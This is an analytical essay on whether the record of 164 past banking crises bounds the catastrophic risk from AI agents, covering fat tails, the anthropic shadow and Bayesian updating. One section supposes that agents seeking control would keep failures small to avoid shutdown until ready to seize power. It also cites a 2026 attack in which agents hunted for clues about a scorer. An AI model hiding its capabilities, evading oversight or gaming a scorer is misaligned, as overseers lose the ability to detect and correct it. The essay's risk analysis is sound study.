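Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic when they published the study, and two of the other researchers helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could usually assess only the potential for harm. They stress that deferring to AI isn't necessarily disempowering, and that someone with GPS loses nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. The results also don't measure influence over society. Everyone in Critch's story could write their personal messages without AI and still be unable to stop the production web.

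A person can also benefit from AI advice and become dependent on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that makes this easier to see:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved with no adviser − what they can expect to achieve with one

The paper measures both quantities by the person's original goals. Suppose someone could have scored 60 alone and scores 80 with an AI adviser. The index is −20, so the adviser has helped. If that person has stopped practising and would now score only 30 without the adviser, the index stays at −20. The paper's second measure, how much people can still secure by their own choices, would reflect the fall from 60 to 30.

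The equivalent for a whole society would be the share of AI decisions that people could still reverse. An auditor could take a random sample of AI decisions on loans, hiring, supply contracts and benefits, ask the people responsible to overturn them, and record how many they managed to change, how long it took and what it cost. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that actions are reversible, which would raise this share. No government appears to publish such a figure. Even a high share could be misleading, because officials who could reverse any single ruling might still be unable to do without the system that made it.

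## What a small output bound implies

Suppose the output bound is correct, and no failure of AI agents will ever cost more output than the worst past crisis. Total harm then has one part with a known limit and several parts without one:

total harm = lost output + deaths + destroyed capacity + foreclosed options + lost control and influence

Adding these up assumes that they share a unit, which is doubtful. Even if they do, a limit on lost output limits total harm only if some rule ties the other harms to it. For comparison, a tenant whose electricity bill can't exceed $100 a month still doesn't know how high her rent could go, unless she also knows something like that rent in her city never exceeds ten times the electricity bill.

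Nobody seems to have published such a rule for AI failures. Three candidates are plausible enough to test: that extinction would end output, that agents able to seize control would also have caused large losses, and that loss of control would show up first as costly failures.

### If everyone died, output would stop

If nobody were alive to work, GDP would fall by 100%. So if GDP will never fall by 100%, not everyone will die. This reasoning is valid, and it doesn't require a price for lives or a view about future generations. It also fits today's economy, in which farms, mines and power stations would soon stop without people to run and repair them. A similar argument applies to irreversible collapse, since output would stay very low afterward.

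The IMF's formula is a poor way to state the bound because it counts only four years of lost output. If output were normal until everyone died about two years and seven months after the start of the crisis, the measured loss would be roughly 143% of a year's GDP, the same as Kuwait's after 1982. If everyone died in the fifth year, the measured loss would be zero. A defender of the bound can fix this by restating it as a limit on how far output may fall in any year, however late.

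That repair doesn't help if AI systems keep producing after everyone has died, as in Critch's story, because humanity could then go extinct even if the bound on output held. This would require machines that can run and maintain mines, chip factories and power grids without people, far beyond what would remain after a failure in today's economy. The rule is therefore much safer to use for the next few years than for a heavily automated future.

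A defender could reply that GDP is a market value and there is no market without human buyers, so extinction always takes GDP to zero, whatever the machines do. But then nobody can know the bound is true without already knowing that people will survive. The evidence for the bound is that output has never fallen to zero in a past crisis. Humanity has also survived every past crisis, and someone who doubts that it will survive future ones has the same reason to doubt that output will stay above zero.

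### Do small losses show that agents are weak?

To take control of a country's institutions, AI agents would need to be very good at hacking, persuasion and working together. Those skills would also let them do enormous damage. Agents already fail often and in many different ways, so if they were that capable, some of their ordinary failures should have caused huge losses by accident. If the losses have all been small, the agents are probably not that capable.

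This inference is reasonable for accidents, which aren't aimed at anything, but poor when the amount of damage depends on what the agents are trying to do. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably did little damage because the agents were mainly looking for clues about a scorer.

Agents that wanted control would also have reasons to avoid expensive failures. A large loss could lead to an investigation and a shutdown, and agents that planned to use power stations and data centres would want them in working order. Such agents might therefore keep losses small until they were ready to take control.

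The losses in the banking record are even weaker evidence, because AI agents didn't cause them. They don't measure how much damage people could do either. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in 2008, and nobody would estimate the damage those weapons could do from the country's banking crisis, in which it lost 30% of a year's GDP. Applying the rule involves the same mistake, because it means inferring what people or agents could do from what they did.

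A long and varied history of failures by agents with wide access would be better evidence of weakness, provided the agents had no reason to hold back. But it would apply only to those agents, and their successors may be more capable. Tests in which agents attempt dangerous tasks in a sealed environment measure ability more directly and can give a result before anyone has lost money.

### Would costly failures come first?

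The remaining rule concerns timing. Even if agents could do great harm, perhaps people would see expensive failures before losing control of them for good. If so, small losses to date would mean that the danger is not close.

There are good reasons to expect some warning. Abilities usually improve gradually, so the first AI agents to resist correction would probably do it badly and break things. Small accidents also outnumber large ones in most industries. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path to catastrophe in which a hazardous process has real effects, spreads widely, defeats attempts to intervene and causes a civilisation-scale disaster from which people fail to recover. On such a path, damage would appear early, while people could still act.

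But they add that several steps can happen at once, and that a path may begin at a later step. Permanent disempowerment need not follow this path, since people can lose their influence gradually without a costly failure.

Even on the more dramatic path, danger can grow without any losses. Sienicki and Sienicki define a capability–control gap:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people can monitor, restrain and interrupt

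Suppose that people can control AI systems with abilities up to 100, and that those abilities rise from 40 to 60, 80 and then 99 over four years. If control works perfectly up to its limit, there are no losses in any of the four years, even though almost no margin is left by the fourth. If abilities reach 120 in the fifth year, the first loss of control may be severe. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed scale for either AI abilities or people's capacity to control them. Real safeguards also have weak spots, so some failures would probably happen earlier. We can't work out from the output bound how many there would be or how much harm they would do.

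The little evidence so far suggests that warnings do come, but that they do little damage. The July attack was one such warning, and a rule that counts only failures causing, say, $1 billion of damage would have missed it.

Researchers could test the rule by recording what each incident cost, how people noticed it and whether worse incidents of the same kind followed, but too few serious cases exist yet for a conclusive test. For now, an absence of costly failures is mildly reassuring about clumsy agents but is little evidence about careful ones or about a gradual loss of influence.

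### The worst of 164 crises

The discussion so far has assumed that the bound is correct, but a future loss could exceed the largest on record. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses the term "Lucretius fallacy" for assuming that the tallest mountain you have seen is the tallest in the world.

The most favourable assumption for the bound is that crises are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The IMF database contains 164 crises, so the next would be the 165th, and each of the 165 would be equally likely to have the largest loss. The probability that the next crisis sets a new record is then 1/165, or 0.6%. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that this result doesn't depend on how the losses are distributed, as long as they are independent and come from the same distribution. The true figure would be a little higher because some of the 164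 crises have no recorded loss.

A bound has to survive every later crisis too. The same reasoning gives

chance that at least one of the next m crises sets a record = m ÷ (164 + m)

The chance that at least one crisis exceeds the worst past loss is 11% for the next 20 crises and 50% for the next 164. Even under the most favourable assumption, future crises will probably exceed that loss at some point.

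### How far a new record could exceed the old one

The 1/165 figure gives no information about the size of the new record. For that, we have to assume something about the tail of the distribution, where the rare large losses are. A common choice is the Pareto distribution. If M is the old record, the chance that a record-breaking loss is larger than x is

(M ÷ x)^α

where a lower α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the average record-breaking loss is

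M × α ÷ (α − 1)

If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, the average loss that exceeds the old record is three times that record at α = 1.5 and eleven times at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite because larger losses don't become rare fast enough to keep it finite.

| α | Average new record ÷ old record | Median new record ÷ old record | Chance that the new record is at least 10 times the old one |
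|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.59 | 3.2% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.88 | 7.9% |
| 0.65 | No finite average | 2.90 | 22% |

When α is 1.1, most new records are less than double the old one, but a few are so large that the average is much higher.

These averages can't apply directly to the IMF's measure, because that measure has an upper limit. A country that produced nothing for four years would lose about 400% of a year's GDP, only 2.8 times Kuwait's loss. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that any loss with an upper limit has a finite average, even if the data make the average look infinite. Counting every loss above 400% as 400% lowers the average new record from 3 times the old one to 1.8 times at α = 1.5, and from 11 times to 2.0 times at α = 1.1.

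Evidence on national output also favours a thin tail. Barro and Jin, in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, estimated α at around 4, using disasters that reduced GDP or consumption per head by at least 10% in 36 countries. An earlier version of the paper put it near 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 7. Brzeziński (2013), in *Relative risk aversion and power-law distribution of macroeconomic disasters*, replicated the results with more data and a more refined method.

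Barro and Jin fitted the tail to the ratio of normal GDP to disaster GDP, which is 2 if GDP halves and 10 if it falls by 90%. With α at 4, a disaster that at least halves GDP has a 0.16% chance of reducing it by 90% or more. With α at 3.5, the chance is 0.36%.

*Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, uses the earlier estimate to argue that economic downturns are not existential concerns because they don't have long tails. This is the closest published argument to the bounding argument, and its conclusion about downturns is fair. But the post contrasts downturns with long-tailed disasters, which it describes as plausible existential risks. To apply its conclusion to AI agents, one would have to show that their failures don't have long tails either.

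There is some reason to think that losses from AI agent failures have no finite average. Such a failure would probably begin more like a cyberattack or a failed system than like a recession. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, collected estimates of the tail index α for many kinds of loss. The average is infinite when α is 1 or less. The estimates are 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, about the same for nuclear accidents, and 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) finds that deaths in pandemics over the past 2,500 years also appear to have no finite average.

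These estimates don't apply neatly to a whole economy, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, and most of its loss may be someone else's gain. Chen and colleagues also accept that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite average.

Setting an upper limit on losses helps only partly, because the average then depends on where the limit is. With α at 0.65, the average new record is about 4.5 times the old one if losses are capped at 10 times the old record, and 30 times if they are capped at 1,000 times. For deaths, the only certain limit is the world's population, which makes the average finite but still includes the case where everyone dies.

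Fat tails also weaken a common reason for optimism about large groups of agents, which is that spreading work among agents that fail independently usually makes a very large total loss less likely. Chen and colleagues prove that spreading the work makes such a loss more likely when α is 1 or less. Suppose that an agent's loss is always at least 1, and exceeds any larger amount x with probability 1/x. If one agent does all the work, the chance of a loss above 10 is 10%. If two independent agents each do half the work, and each one's loss is halved, the chance of a total loss above 10 rises to 11.5%. It rises because either agent could now cause an enormous loss, and halving the losses is not enough to compensate.

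### Are AI failures draws from the same pool?

Exchangeability is hard to believe for AI failures. All the crises in the database happened in economies that people ran, so there are almost no past draws from a world full of AI agents. Krug shows how particular changes in the pool affect the chance of a new record.

- Crises become more frequent. If the number per decade doubled every decade, about half of all decades would bring a new record, compared with one in ten by the tenth decade if the number stayed the same.
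- Crises get steadily worse. For one standard distribution of extreme values, if losses drift upwards by a tenth of their spread with each crisis, the long-run chance that any given crisis sets a record is 9.5%, instead of 0.6% and falling.
- Losses spread out. If the tail is a power law with an α of 1.5 and the width of the distribution grows in proportion to the number of crises, the chance at the 165th is about 1.5%.

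Danielsson and Uthemann's model points to the last of these, since they expect AI to calm small disturbances but worsen rare large ones. More automation could also make failures more frequent.

On the other side, governments learn from crises, and they now have deposit insurance and stricter rules on bank capital. Kuwait's record has stood since 1982, which gives no sign that crises in economies run by people are getting larger. However, this evidence would help predict AI failures only if AI agents changed little about how crises work.

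The entries are also not independent. Many banking crises began together in 2007 and 2008, so the 164 entries contain less information than 164 separate events would. Each entry also covers a single country, whereas a failure that hit every large economy at once would have almost no precedent.

### Disasters that leave no one to record them

The historical record might also be biased, because an event that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that could have wiped them out.

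Their simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose the chance of one during some long period is 50%, and humanity survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' histories. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls toward zero.

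Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence. We are less likely to survive if eruptions are common, so our survival is evidence that they are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel, and that people with a long enough history should estimate the risk from the frequency they observe.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. The chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely under the lower rate. Among survivors, a history with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely under the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. We get the same answer by ignoring survival and comparing how likely one eruption in 11 periods is under each rate.

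Thomas compares this to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. Once you have counted the heads, the dog's silence gives you no further evidence about whether the coin is fair.

His reply is convincing for a risk that stays the same over time. It assumes that ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't change with how many people exist to do it, and he expects some philosophers to dispute that.

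The dispute matters less for AI than for volcanoes. Banking crises leave almost everyone alive, so this bias hardly affects the record of them. It could affect the broader claim that no past disaster has ended humanity, but Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards and say that deep history generally tells us little about human-made dangers. If Thomas is right, our survival is good evidence that the old risks were low, but it isn't evidence about the risk from a technology that didn't exist then.

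### Updating a 5% risk

The bounding argument treats small past losses as proof, but they could still count as evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. Suppose that before looking at past losses, someone gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that interaction among AI agents will lead to an existential catastrophe. Let r be how likely small past losses are if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely they are if it is false. The new probability is

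0.05 × r ÷ (0.05 × r + 0.95)

The last column of the table assumes that small losses were practically certain if the hypothesis is false.

| r | New probability | Chance of larger losses by now if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | None |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 1 in 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 4 in 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 49 in 50 |

Concluding that interaction among agents adds almost nothing to existential risk requires a ratio close to the bottom row. That means being nearly certain that past losses would already have been larger if agents were going to cause a catastrophe.

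A ratio that low is indefensible for the 164 banking crises, because they involved only human institutions and nearly all of them happened before anyone had built AI agents like today's. Kuwait's loss in 1982 would have been the same whether or not AI agents turn out to be dangerous decades later.

The ratio might still be somewhat below 1, because past crises show how well societies cope with economic disruption. Suppose that 1 of the 5 percentage points comes from agents wrecking the economy, and the other 4 from routes such as a seizure of power or gradual disempowerment. If small past losses are 0.2 times as likely under the economic route and equally likely under the others, the economic risk falls from 1% to 0.2%. The total falls only to 4.2%, for an overall ratio of 0.84. The overall ratio would be 0.2 only if the whole risk came from economic disruption. A ratio between 0.8 and 1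 therefore seems defensible.

The record of AI agents so far is better evidence, but there is little of it. Few companies run dense networks of different agents, so even a dangerous technology would have had little opportunity to cause a large loss. If each of the next five years brought only small losses, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 each time, a 5% probability would fall to 1.7%. This assumes that each year provides a new test, with agents that have more access and ability than before. The calculation also fails if capable agents avoid costly mistakes until they are ready to act. In that case the ratio could be above 1, and a year of small losses would slightly raise the probability.

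The starting figure also matters, and 5% is only an illustration. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 from the track records of things it might resemble, such as earlier dangerous inventions and the arrival of humans among other species. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them. He calls the exercise rough and the figures a starting point. His estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would control are much higher, at 5% to 60%, which is another reason not to treat extinction as the only outcome.

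Freitas-Groff also shows why a clean record doesn't reduce an estimate to zero. For inventions that people once feared might end humanity, he uses a standard starting assumption. After n cases without an extinction, it gives a probability of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) that the next case causes one. Applied to 164 banking crises, the formula gives a 0.3% chance that the next one kills everyone. That is too high, because the formula uses only the count and leaves out what we know about how banks fail. We know much less about how AI agents fail, so an estimate for them depends more on the starting assumption.

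### What the record does support

Past crises are good evidence against one scenario, in which AI agents crash markets or freeze payments and civilisation collapses from the economic damage alone. Countries have lost more than a year's output in a banking crisis and still had governments, schools and farms afterwards. The distribution of national output losses seems to have a thin tail, meaning that extreme losses are very rare.

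This evidence is weaker if agents fail too quickly for a government rescue or disable the systems officials would use for one. It also leaves out political harm like the harm that followed Germany's 1931 crisis.

The record of past crises is also a useful check on forecasts of lost output. At the 2025 level of $111.3 trillion a year, the world produces about $445 trillion in four years, so failing agents couldn't destroy $500 trillion of output in that time unless output first grew a great deal. A loss of $200 trillion is possible, but it is more than the roughly $160 trillion the world would lose if it suffered a loss proportional to Kuwait's. Anyone who forecasts it should explain what would keep output so low for so long, and why governments and companies couldn't repair the damage as they have before.
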